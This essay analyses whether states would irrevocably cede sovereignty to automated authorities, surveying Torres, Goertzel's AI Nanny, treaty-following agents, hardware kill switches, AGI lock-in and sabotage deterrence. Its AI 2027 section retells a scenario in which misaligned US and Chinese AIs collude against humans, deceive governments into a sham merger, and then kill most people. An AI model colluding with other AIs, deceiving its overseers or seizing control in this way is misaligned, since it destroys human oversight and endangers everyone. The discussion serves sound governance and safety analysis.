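# Whether States Would Permanently Hand Sovereignty to an Automated Authority, and When It Could Be Rational

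## The question and the terms it uses

Whether states would permanently hand sovereignty to an automated authority is a question in political theory, international relations and AI safety research. Sovereignty means a state's final authority over its territory and its independence from outside command. An automated authority is a technical system that decides or enforces rules binding on states without a human decision each time. Some writers argue that advanced technology could leave states so exposed to attack, by one another or by small groups, that they would hand the job of keeping the peace to such a system and give up the means of taking that power back. Whether a state would have good reason to accept this is a separate question from whether any state is likely to, and the answers may differ.

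### The film and the argument

The plainest version of the idea appears in Robert Wise's 1951 film *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, which predates the term "artificial intelligence". A visitor, Klaatu, lands in Washington with a robot called Gort and tells a gathering of scientists how other planets ended war among themselves. They built a race of robots to patrol space and act automatically against an aggressor at the first sign of violence. The planets gave the robots absolute power to police them in matters of aggression, and Klaatu adds, "This power cannot be revoked." In return, the planets live without armies. They are not concerned with how Earth governs itself, but the robots will destroy Earth if it carries its violence into space.

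Scientific American's *Reel Life* treats the speech as a thinly veiled defence of the young United Nations. The comparison is loose, because governments on the Security Council vote before responding to a breach and any of the five permanent members can block the response, whereas nobody votes before Gort acts. The critic John Brosnan objected that handing basic rights to a machine "smacks of totalitarianism". The film scholar Kozlovic (2013), in *Robert Wise's The Day the Earth Stood Still Part I*, answers that the planets chose the arrangement deliberately and that it covers only aggression. That reply works for the planets that built the robots, but Earth gets an ultimatum. A population that accepts because refusal means obliteration may be acting sensibly, but its acceptance doesn't show that the arrangement is good.

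Two details complicate Klaatu's account. A spoken phrase stops Gort in the middle of an attack, so someone can still halt a single action even though no one can withdraw the robots' mandate. And in Harry Bates's 1940 story "Farewell to the Master", the basis for the screenplay, the robot turns out to be the master and the visitor its companion.

The scholarly form of the idea comes from the philosopher Émile P. Torres, then writing as Phil Torres. Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, starts from weapons in the hands of private people, where the film starts from war between planets. The argument runs as follows:

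1. Dual-use technologies, meaning those with both peaceful and harmful applications, are giving small groups and even individuals a destructive capacity that only states used to have.
2. Some of these people would use it.
3. States therefore lose the ability to enforce the rule of law and to protect their citizens.
4. Mass surveillance, which some scholars recommend as a limited sacrifice of liberal principle, does not repair the loss, because a state that can no longer enforce its law cannot reliably act on what it sees.
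5. The only plausible escape, at least from the present vantage point, is a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence, i.e., a machine far more capable than people and reliably devoted to their welfare. A "post-singularity social contract" would be its foundation.

The word "supersingleton" builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "singleton". His *What Is a Singleton?* (2006) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. The definition doesn't specify who or what the agency is, so a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a machine would all qualify. Later writers sometimes use the word more narrowly. Zweibelson (2023), in *The Singleton Paradox*, uses it for a future artificial intelligence. The broad sense is more useful here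 because it separates the question of whether the world needs a single top authority from the question of whether a machine should be that authority. Torres's conclusion answers both questions together.

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* (2018), a review on the blog Bayesian Investor of the book that contains Torres's chapter, accepts that some people may want to kill everyone but faults the arithmetic, because Torres treats the risk from each person as independent. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people could each attempt such an attack, and that each has one chance in a million per year of succeeding. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent in a year and close to certainty in ten. Now suppose there is an even chance that some lasting common obstacle, such as a production step nobody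 can master outside a large laboratory, defeats every attempt. The ten-year figure then cannot exceed 50 per cent, however many people try. Even that figure would lead a state to look hard for a remedy, so the objection affects the size of the danger more than its existence.

The step to the supersingleton is weaker. Torres reaches it by elimination, so the argument depends on having considered all the plausible alternatives. The reviewer also expects that a superintelligence would probably rely on mass surveillance itself, in which case Torres has rejected surveillance only by a state too weak to act on it. A singleton can also create extinction risks of its own, and Torres assumes one wise and stable enough not to. The chapter's practical recommendation is modest: Torres asks researchers to give priority to the control problem, which is how to make sure that such a machine would improve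 human lives, and does not ask governments to sign anything. Torres has since become a critic of the race to build artificial general intelligence, and co-organised a 2024 conference on resisting it.

### Sovereignty as a bundle of powers

The film and the chapter involve very different transfers of sovereignty. Klaatu's robots police the space between planets and leave each planet's internal affairs alone. Torres's authority has to find a single dangerous person in a rented laboratory, so it must operate inside every state. The phrase "giving up sovereignty" covers both cases but is too imprecise to describe either one well.

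Sovereignty is more precisely a bundle of powers that a state can hold or give up separately. The political scientist Stephen Krasner made a related point in *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999). He distinguished a state's legal recognition, its freedom from outside interference, its effective control at home and its control over what crosses its borders, and showed that states often have some of these without the others. For a proposal about an automated authority, the relevant powers are making war, arming, taxing, making law and leaving agreements. The film's planets have given up making war and, since they keep no armies, arming as well, but they keep their own laws. Klaatu never mentions tax, though the patrols presumably need funding. Under Torres's scheme, a state might still tax and legislate on most subjects but lose the final say over how its own residents are watched and stopped.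 The power over law can also be divided, because making rules and enforcing them are different jobs. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) treats AI agents that enforce law as a further step that compounds the difficulties of letting them draft it.

Thomas Hobbes held that a sovereign's powers cannot be separated. *Sovereign AI* (2025), a paper on national control of AI, contrasts this view with the political theorist David Held's picture of states enmeshed in international processes. Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a sovereign who gives away the army keeps the courts in vain, because nobody can then carry out their judgments. His claim has not held up in general, since members of the euro area do not issue their own currency and are still states. But it is a fair warning about armed force, because a state that has given up its army depends partly on whoever has one to let it keep its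 other powers.

Whether a state can withdraw is also a separate question from how much power it gives up. A state that gives up its weapons but may withdraw on notice can eventually rearm, while one that gives up only a little power but also loses the right to withdraw cannot correct the bargain if it later finds it has given up too much.

### Delegation and the irrevocable grant

Delegation means letting another body use a power while keeping the right to take it back. Parliaments, for example, let central banks set interest rates but can amend the statute that allows it. An irrevocable grant is a transfer that the giver cannot take back. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that existing delegation works because the delegating body can monitor the other body, judge its performance and revoke its mandate. If the delegate is a machine that understands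 those delegating to it far better than they understand it, all three abilities weaken together, and the arrangement may stop being delegation even if its legal text stays the same.

Making a grant of sovereignty irrevocable is meant to solve a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. For example, a robot police force would not deter a planet that could switch it off on the morning of an invasion. But permanence also means that the grant cannot be withdrawn if the machine goes wrong.

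"Irrevocable" can describe three different obstacles, and a proposal may involve any combination of them.

A treaty or constitution may forbid withdrawal. On its own, this legal obstacle is the weakest, because a government willing to break the rule and able to bear the consequences may still leave.

Withdrawing from the automated authority may be lawful and physically possible but still ruinous. A country that disbanded its army thirty years ago and let its arms industry close would be vulnerable for years while it rebuilt them. This obstacle grows over time, even if nobody planned it.

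**Force.** The receiver may be able to physically prevent withdrawal. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for advanced AI, describes a more capable newcomer who locks in a system that the original inhabitants cannot undo. Gort is another example, since no weapon on Earth can damage him.

An exit clause, the part of a treaty that says when and how a party may leave, removes only the legal obstacle. It does little for a country that would suffer too much by leaving, and nothing for one that the machine can stop. For this reason, Rost requires both technical and legal guarantees that people can shut down or correct a governing machine, and says that the body responsible for overriding it should be able to do so with the abilities it has. One obstacle can also follow another. *On visions of a good future for humanity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises the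 possibility of a partial and voluntary loss of control suddenly becoming permanent and coercive.

AI could make it easier to create irrevocable commitments deliberately. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that advanced systems might let people or countries make strongly binding commitments of indefinite length, including a credible promise to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction even if retaliating would harm their own interests. Human institutions have never had a dependable way to do this, because officials can refuse orders and successors can repeal laws.

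### Hobbes and Kant on a common power over states

The best-known irrevocable version of the "social contract" in Torres's phrase is Hobbes's. Hobbes argues that people without a common power over them live in fear of one another, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with allies. They cannot rely on promises, because whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow. So each person agrees with every other to authorise a single sovereign, either one ruler or an assembly, to act for them all. The grant is irrevocable because the subjects make the contract with one another and the sovereign is not a party to it, so nothing the sovereign does can count as a breach that releases them. However, nobody can give up the right to defend their own life, and the duty to obey lasts only as long as the sovereign can protect them. A state could invoke that second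 limit against a machine that failed to protect it, although this would help little if the machine could still compel obedience.

*Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Torres, Nautilus) describes Hobbes's sovereign as a referee with a monopoly on the legitimate use of force, and considers whether future species might set up a cosmic one. Hobbes himself did not argue that even states need a sovereign above them. He wrote that sovereigns face each other like gladiators, with weapons pointed and with forts and spies along their frontiers, but that this protects their subjects' work and so does not lead to the misery individuals suffer without a government. Spinoza's *Political Treatise* (1677) also distinguishes states from individuals, on the grounds that a commonwealth can keep watch while a man on his own must sleep every night.

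Both reasons depend on states being able to protect the people inside them, which Torres's premises deny. Hobbes's case for a common power extends to states if weapons that small groups can build really do make a state as vulnerable as a sleeping man. Otherwise, his exemption for states still holds. Much of the disagreement over an automated authority is therefore empirical, and philosophical arguments about consent can't settle it.

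Immanuel Kant accepted more of the argument's premises than Hobbes did but still rejected its conclusion. *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) holds that states without a common law are in a condition of war, and that reason, strictly followed, points to a world republic. Since states do not want one, Kant settles for a league of free states that keeps the peace among its members without coercive power over them. He also preferred separate states to a single power that absorbs the rest, because he thought that laws lose their force as the territory under them grows, and that a universal monarchy becomes a "soulless despotism" that finally collapses into anarchy. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he proposed a congress of states that, unlike the union of the American states, its members could dissolve at any time.

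Automated enforcement need not weaken with distance, which answers Kant's worry that a world government could not govern. But it makes the worry about despotism worse, because Kant expected a despotic world government to fall apart, and a machine might prevent that. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a global government's constitution could last for an extremely long time if there were no rival states and AI locked it in.

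### Rational for whom

Acceptance is rational for a party if, given what it wants and believes, it does better by accepting than by choosing any other option. A state, its rulers and its people want different things, so the question must be asked separately for each. For the state as a lasting institution, survival with its borders intact may justify almost any concession. Its rulers may care more about staying in office, and if the authority's mandate against "violence" extends to uprisings, a permanent guarantee of peace would also protect them from revolution. Other rulers would lose from the same grant, such as a general whose position depends on the army it abolishes. The people might gain the most from an end to war but lose the means of removing a bad government. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) gives a reason to expect these interests to diverge further. States have had to restrain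 their own drive for self-preservation because they depended on human populations, and a state that runs on AI would depend on them much less. "The people" also includes those born after the grant takes effect, who would live under it longest and cannot be consulted.

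## Specify what the machine would decide and enforce

Whether a state, its rulers or its people would gain from an automated authority depends on what the authority would decide. Published proposals range from having a state's own software refuse certain orders from its officials to giving a machine a monopoly of force that could keep a rule in place for millions of years. For each proposal, a government would need to know who writes the rules, what the machine can do to a violator and how a state could withdraw.

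### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

Treaty-following AI gives away the least sovereignty. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi expect states to carry out more and more of their business through AI agents, which take instructions in ordinary language and act on them without supervision. They propose that states build these agents to obey instructions unless a goal or an action would breach a named treaty.

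Suppose two states agree not to attack each other's power grids by computer, and an official in one of them orders an agent to prepare such an attack. In the simplest version of the proposal, the agent reasons in writing before it acts:

1. It checks whether the goal, or any step it plans towards the goal, raises an issue under the treaty.
2. It finds the provision that might apply and works through the plausible readings.
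3. If the text is unclear, it consults other relevant international law, or the rulings of an arbitral body attached to the treaty, and ranks the readings.
4. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach and compares the result with an acceptable level of legal risk, which the treaty may define.
5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and may suggest another way to proceed. Otherwise it goes ahead.

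Fully reviewing every action would be slow and expensive, so the agent might reserve full review for doubtful cases, reuse reasoning other agents recorded in similar situations, or ask a specialised legal agent.

The proposal addresses a commitment problem. An agent loyal only to its government might break a treaty without orders whenever doing so looked useful. It would be less likely than a human official to leak the violation and would have little reason to fear prosecution. Other states could not easily tell such a violation from deliberate policy, so even an honest government would struggle to show that it would keep its promises. Building the treaty into the agents would help, and might reduce the need for inspections that expose military secrets. Each party would still have to confirm that the treaty was built into the agents the other was actually running, and that it stayed there.

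States still negotiate, ratify and amend the treaty, and they can name a court or panel to interpret it. The agents do not sign it, and Maas and Olasunkanmi do not want to make them legal persons with duties of their own. Maas and Olasunkanmi instead treat the treaty as an "infrastructural" constraint, comparable to the written principles that AI companies already train their models to follow. The agents do keep some discretion. For example, an agent would be the first to decide whether probing a grid's defences counts as attacking it. A sophisticated agent might even reason that it is free to act because treaties bind states and it is not a state. One remedy is for the treaty to name the AI models it covers.

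A treaty-following agent enforces the treaty only by refusing to break it. It does not punish its own government or act against another one. A determined government could give the refused task to human officers, or to an agent in a department outside the treaty's scope, which is one reason to consider covering every agent a state deploys. Maas and Olasunkanmi leave the terms of withdrawal open, so the treaty could contain an ordinary exit clause, and a government that had left could retrain or replace its agents. Leaving would be harder once agents did most of the state's work. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that the method could make some promises nearly irrevocable, such as a promise to share the future benefits of AI. They judged that the agents available when they wrote were too brittle for the job.

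### Keys to one another's computers

Treaty-following agents give other states no leverage over a government that removes the treaty from them, but shared hardware keys would provide some. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes fitting AI chips with a tamper-proof enclosure and a "guarantee processor", a component that can verify and restrict how the chip is used. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could be given the power to set the restrictions. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a design in which the chip can respond to a break-in attempt by permanently disabling itself before the attacker bypasses the restrictions.

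*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes several uses for such chips, including a mutual veto. In its simplest form, each bloc of states can disable much of the others' AI computing through an operating licence, which the chips need to run. Aarne and Petrie do not expect blocs to use the veto regularly, but it would give a state that was falling behind leverage to press the leader to slow down or share its technology. They compare it to a less explosive form of mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states deter a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage the AI project behind it.

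How much power a state gives away depends on what the key controls. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a narrow version, in which the chips for a frontier training run start working only after every party has cryptographically approved the job, while existing AI systems keep running. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed a much broader control. According to Windows Central, industrial-scale AI hardware would need weekly signatures from up to three major international bodies, and the signatures would work for all devices or for none. Nobody could use such a system to cripple one rival, because withholding a signature would stop everyone's machines. This may make it easier to accept than a bloc-by-bloc veto, although any stoppage would be far more disruptive.

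In all these versions, people make the decision and the hardware carries it out. The chips decide more under what Aarne and Petrie call a ruleset-based agreement. Most AI chips would enforce common rules automatically, for example by blocking the training of a model above a certain size unless it passed safety checks. They would accept new rules only when all the participating states, or a large share of them, had signed them. The rules must be ones a chip can apply. A chip can measure the size of a training run, but it can't easily detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs.

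A government could not leave such an agreement overnight, because it could not rewrite the rules on its own chips. A state that can produce advanced chips independently could leave gradually by making them without the guarantee processor, which would give the others time to react. Aarne and Petrie point out that no state has the full supply chain for advanced chips, and that states could deliberately keep it divided. A country that imports its chips would have to find a supplier outside the agreement or do without. Because repairs need joint signature, a state that secretly found a way to free its own chips from the rules could refuse to sign the repair and remain the only state not bound by them.

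A state whose banks, hospitals and air defences ran on licensed chips would have given foreign governments a means of coercion comparable to a blockade, even though the keys do not directly control territory, taxes or armies. Aarne and Petrie think the hardware could also protect sovereignty, since a leading state might use it to show that its AI work will not undermine other states' nuclear deterrents, but they expect this to be extremely hard to verify. The engineering is also unfinished, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists the secure processor and the tamper-proof enclosure among the key difficulties.

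### A guardian with a time limit

The "AI Nanny" would control almost everything, not just computing. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, starts, like Torres, from the growing destructive power of small groups. Goertzel, an AI researcher, adds that halting technology is impractical and that permanently restraining it would be undesirable. Goertzel proposes a guardian that would keep the world under control while people work out how to bring about a good "Singularity", the point at which machines far beyond human intelligence transform the world. Goertzel developed the idea in a 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*.

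The Nanny would be a generally intelligent machine, about as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems across the world and control a very large force of robots. Its designers would program its goals in advance, including helping to end disease and the scarcity of food, water and housing. They would also program it not to change its goals or rapidly alter its own intelligence, and to avoid any action a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have a mandate to prevent technologies that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals.

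Governments might commission the original list, but after that the machine interprets it. The majority safeguard leaves the Nanny much discretion because nobody votes, and it estimates what people would think of an action they may never hear about. The safeguard also counts people, not states, so a small country could be outnumbered on its own affairs. If the Nanny concluded that a laboratory was developing a forbidden technology, it could find the laboratory through its surveillance and close it with its robots, even if the host government objected.

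Goertzel intends all this to be temporary and sets a limit of 200 years, which he concedes is somewhat arbitrary. But when the term ends, the Nanny must cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI. The list of goals doesn't include returning power to governments, so a state that agreed to the Nanny would lose its powers for good unless the successor chose to give them back. The 2012 article also considers a Nanny that would hold off the Singularity forever. A state that wanted to leave early could only try to persuade the machine that it had misunderstood its goals. Goertzel includes an instruction to be open to such suggestions, but admits that the Nanny might misinterpret that instruction too.

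Installing a Nanny would require either a single party acting without permission or closer cooperation among the most powerful governments than exists today. Goertzel finds both routes conceivable, but only the cooperative one would be a grant of sovereignty, since the other would be a conquest. *Nanny AI*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, also reports an objection from the researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that making a Nanny safe would mean solving most of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence. If they are right, Goertzel's case loses one of its main premises, that the temporary guardian is much easier to build than the final system.

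### Replacing both sides' machines in stages

Goertzel does not explain how armed rivals who distrust each other would get as far as a common authority. Kokotajlo and Lifland, in *AI 2027*, offer a mechanism, within a story that they hope will not come true. The United States and China race to build superintelligence, and in the branch of the story where neither slows down, their AIs direct an enormous arms build-up. In 2029 the two countries end the standoff by agreeing to replace both AIs with a single successor, Consensus-1. The method has four parts:

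1. The two sides design the successor together. It either pursues a compromise between their interests or always obeys an agreed treaty. *AI 2027* describes this as impossible today but easy once researchers can make a superintelligence follow a specification, the written statement of goals and rules that an AI system is trained to follow. The treaty would then serve as the specification.
2. Each country transfers its infrastructure to the successor in stages, while the other side monitors the work.
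3. The transferred part obeys the treaty, and no longer obeys the government on whose territory it stands. A country that defects when the replacement is 30 per cent complete must therefore fight that 30 per cent of its own infrastructure at the same time as all of its adversary's.
4. Either side can hide data centres that run treaty-violating AIs. Once most of a country's infrastructure has changed over, that infrastructure has to hunt for the hidden sites and expose them.

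An example shows why the stages matter. Suppose each country's infrastructure is worth 100 units in a fight and both replace it at the same pace. Before they start, a defector has 100 units against 100. When 30 per cent has been replaced, it has 70 against 130 (30 at home and 100 abroad), and at 90 per cent it has 10 against 190. The first steps carry little risk, because a country that defects at once restores the old standoff. Unequal strength delays this effect but does not remove it. If one country starts with 200 units and the other with 100, the stronger one has the advantage until a quarter of the work is done, when it has 150 units against 50 at home and 100 abroad. The weaker country is never in a worse position than at the start.

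This reasoning requires the two sides to keep pace with each other and the new machines to side with the treaty. In the story, the machines do not. The American and Chinese AIs are both misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend, and they have already agreed to support each other against humans. They propose the deal themselves and present Consensus-1 as a system that wants both nations, and everyone else, to flourish. The United States replaces its chips in a ceremony under international monitoring, and China does much the same. The deal is a sham because Consensus-1 inherits the distorted values of the two AIs that designed it. It has no rival, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

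This story shows a gap in the method, though it isn't evidence that any of this will happen. The staged replacement does let two parties that distrust each other make a binding bargain, but in the story those parties are the AIs. Monitors can count the chips that have switched over and still be unable to tell what the new system is trying to do.

The follow-up scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) adds some practical drawbacks. In it, Consensus-1 enforces an arms-control treaty for AI and has to run on most of the world's AI chips, using new hardware that can run nothing else. Making enough of that hardware takes nearly a year. Until the first of it arrives, governments shut down roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. Consensus-1 will also enforce a secret agreement among three AIs to divide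 up outer space. In government, only the most senior American officials know about it. Humanity survives, but the two misaligned AIs take three-quarters of space, and the Chinese government, which signed the treaty, later falls as countries join a world government under American leadership.

A state could abandon the process in its early stages with tolerable losses, but after the last stage it would have no infrastructure of its own to take the power back.

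### Keeping a rule in place

An authority without rivals could still change over time, as human institutions do when new people reinterpret the rules they inherit. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), argue that an institution run by artificial general intelligence could instead pursue the same goals for at least millions of years, and possibly trillions.

The institution would first have to preserve its goals. Written rules often give no clear answer in situations their drafters did not foresee, so the institution could instead store an entire artificial mind, or an emulation of a human one, and consult it on each new case. Digital error correction would keep the record intact. For example, suppose the institution keeps three copies of every bit and regularly corrects any copy that disagrees with the other two. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption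 between checks, the chance that at least two copies of a bit are corrupted together, making the correction fail, is about three in a trillion. Copies stored elsewhere would protect against local disasters.

A working system also has to learn, and learning might shift its values even though the stored original stays unchanged. For important decisions, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the institution start fresh copies of the original, give them information in different ways and have them discuss the answer. It could frequently reset the systems that do routine work, and use majority votes among systems with different experiences to cancel out random drift. Voting would not help if the same experience pushed every system in the same direction. A very cautious institution could keep its systems away from such experiences, in the extreme case by halting progress in philosophy or even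 technology.

Finally, the institution would need uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then produce enough loyal AI systems to outnumber everyone else, and watch people closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength or escaping to uninhabited parts of space. Even an institution with a narrow purpose would need this dominance. If its only goal were to ban certain weapons, an example Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give, it would still have to prevent anybody from becoming strong enough to repeal the ban. Klaatu's robots also have unlimited force to carry out a limited mandate.

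Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, that developers can reliably give such systems the intended goals, and that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself. They draw conclusions about what would then be feasible, but leave open whether anyone would do it. They allow that almost nobody might want to create an institution whose goal they could not change later.

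Permanence is also a design choice. An institution could resist every influence except the decisions of certain people, and another of the example goals is to ensure that future decisions are made democratically. The same methods could therefore protect an amendment procedure or a right to leave as firmly as they protect a ban. Proponents of an irrevocable grant have to explain why theirs should contain neither, and they would usually cite the commitment problem.

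### The designs compared

In the table, scope is how much of a state's business the machine can reach, and discretion is how much it decides for itself. Force is what it can do to a state that resists, and reversibility is how easily the state could take back the power it gave up. The scores are rough and assume each design works as described to the states that accept it.

| Design | Scope | Discretion | Force | Reversibility |
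|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty-following AI | Low: the conduct of a state's own agents under a named treaty | Medium: agents interpret the text, subject to human rulings | None beyond refusing an order | High: withdraw, then retrain or replace the agents |
| Shared hardware keys | Medium: AI computing and whatever depends on it | Low: people sign, or chips apply fixed tests | Medium: can halt computing | Medium for states that can make advanced chips, low for importers |
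| AI Nanny | Very high: technology, security and much of the economy | Very high: interprets broad goals and predicts public opinion | Very high: worldwide surveillance and robots | None for a state; control passes to another AI within 200 years |
| Consensus-1 | High: the infrastructure of every party | High, but lower if a precise treaty binds it | Very high once replacement is complete | Falls at each stage and ends at none |
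| AGI-based institution | As wide as its goals, plus the suppression of any rival | Medium to high: applies fixed goals to new cases | Very high: a monopoly of force | None, unless its goals include a way to change them |

A completed Consensus-1 would permanently transfer sovereignty to an automated authority, as would an AGI-based institution with no amendment procedure. The AI Nanny would in effect do the same if governments installed it by agreement, because they would not regain their powers when its time limit expired. Treaty-following AI and shared hardware keys would not, since they restrict how a state uses one technology and leave most of its other powers alone. They would come closest if a chip ruleset were imposed on a country that cannot make its own chips and has come to depend on them for its defence.

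## Identify the loss that would make a state consider it

An authority with a monopoly of force would take most of a state's sovereign powers, so a government would consider one only if it expected to lose about as much by refusing. Writers on AI and security describe four losses that large. A rival could gain a decisive lead, a state could come to depend on AI that another government controls, small groups could acquire weapons that no police force can keep from them, or a government could lose control of AI on its own territory. These losses would affect different states, and different evidence would reveal them. All four have remedies that leave a state most of its powers, and a handover makes sense only if it would work better than those remedies.

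### A rival with a decisive lead

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Great powers have the most to lose if a rival gains one, because they are used to having no superior. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first state to build superintelligence will gain such a lead. It contrasts this with a "replacement doctrine", the belief that AI will take over much human work without giving anyone the means to defeat everyone else. A government that holds the replacement doctrine has no reason to consider a handover out of fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage.

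The dominance doctrine depends on AI systems taking over AI research. Suppose two states' systems double in capability every six months and one state is six months ahead. It stays twice as capable as its rival, which is useful but hardly decisive. Now suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The leader would complete an unlimited number of doublings within a year, by which time its rival would have completed one. Shortages of chips and energy would slow this down, although supporters of the doctrine expect AI to help relieve them. The leader would then use its systems to develop weapons that could disable its rivals' defences cheaply.

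A government would find it hard to tell how far this process had gone. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI capability can't be counted like aircraft or missiles, and that assessments of it are often inaccurate. Evidence about nuclear forces would be more useful. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries but nuclear deterrence still holds, from a "strategic monopoly", in which deterrence fails too. For a nuclear power, only a strategic monopoly would be a loss comparable to a handover. Signs that a rival could find hidden submarines or intercept nearly every missile would therefore matter much more than a high score on a reasoning test.

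The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI can deliver such a monopoly. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that a state without advanced AI can keep the ability to destroy some of an attacker's cities, which makes it dangerous to invade and hard to extort. The state could disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks. If missile defences became nearly perfect, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's territory in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. A disarming strike also needs a very large number of things to go right together. For example, an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 weapons would have only about a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all, if the failures were independent.

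Fearon admits having no reply to an AI that could blackmail or brainwash a country's leaders. Rendall and colleagues add that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. Fearon's argument still counters the most commonly described routes to a monopoly, but it offers little to a state without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally.

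For a nuclear power that remains worried, Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the deterrence by sabotage to which Aarne and Petrie compare their chip veto. If a state made a bid for dominance, its rivals could climb a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. They spy on the developers' communications, devices and facilities.
2. They covertly steal the model or degrade its training.
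3. They openly attack data centres or the power plants that supply them by computer.
4. They attack the same targets physically.
5. They widen the conflict, for instance by threatening assets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotaging a rival's AI project is relatively easy, because nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles and building one underground takes three to five times as long. They want states to make the escalation ladder common knowledge, put data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals do not mistake a commercial service for a bid for power.

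This arrangement leaves each state its army, its laws and its own judgement about when to act, and takes away only the freedom to build superintelligence alone. But someone still has to decide when a rival's project has become threatening, using the same poor measurements. Rendall and colleagues also note that cyberattacks may not be enough, and find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves do not intend the standoff to last for decades.

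The rivals could also agree to stop developing superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that, under certain conditions, a moratorium serves a state's own interest. One possible reason is that winning is worth less the more likely the winner is to lose control of what it has built. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition, verify each other's compliance and govern the agreement through an Executive Council. Hendrycks and colleagues object that armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would ban, and that a treaty without verification would be ineffective. If the parties could solve the verification problem, however, they would remove much of the danger without giving a machine authority over them.

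### Dependence on another government's models

A middle power is a state with real economic or diplomatic weight that is not a leading developer of AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that such a state can regulate how people use a model but not its creation, because it has no frontier developer on its territory. It therefore risks losing access to something it needs because of another government's decision.

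On 12 June 2026 the United States showed how quickly this could happen. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm Washington time to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. To comply, Anthropic switched the models off for every customer, including Americans. The directive gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and disagreed that a narrow flaw justified a recall. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the directive (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

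The models returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article on the American licensing arrangements that followed, lists as an open question whether the government's unpublished framework for frontier models prevents companies from sharing those models with foreign governments. A middle power therefore can't tell from the published rules whether its access is secure.

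Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, wrote that Washington had in effect used a "kill switch" for the first time. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that the French presidential candidate Gabriel Attal compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, but its own assessment is calmer. It notes that European users could turn to a comparable OpenAI model or to open alternatives a few months behind, and that few European public services or critical systems yet relied on American models. According to the commentary, it is also plausible that the US government wanted to block Fable for everyone and used export controls as the available tool. The episode is good evidence that a foreign government can cut off access, but weak evidence that it wants to use this power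 against allies. To judge its exposure, a middle power would need to know which essential services would stop after a cut-off and how long moving them to another supplier would take.

The longer-term danger is greater. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), by Alex Amadori and colleagues, assumes rapid progress without international coordination. Under that assumption, middle powers have little chance of winning a race to superintelligence and cannot make the superpowers stop. They may choose what Amadori and colleagues call the "Vassal's Wager", which means allying with one superpower and hoping it wins. The wager succeeds only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a ruinous war. If each condition had an even chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were, the wager would succeed one time in eight. Even if the wager succeeded, the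 middle power would have no recourse against a patron that violated its sovereignty.

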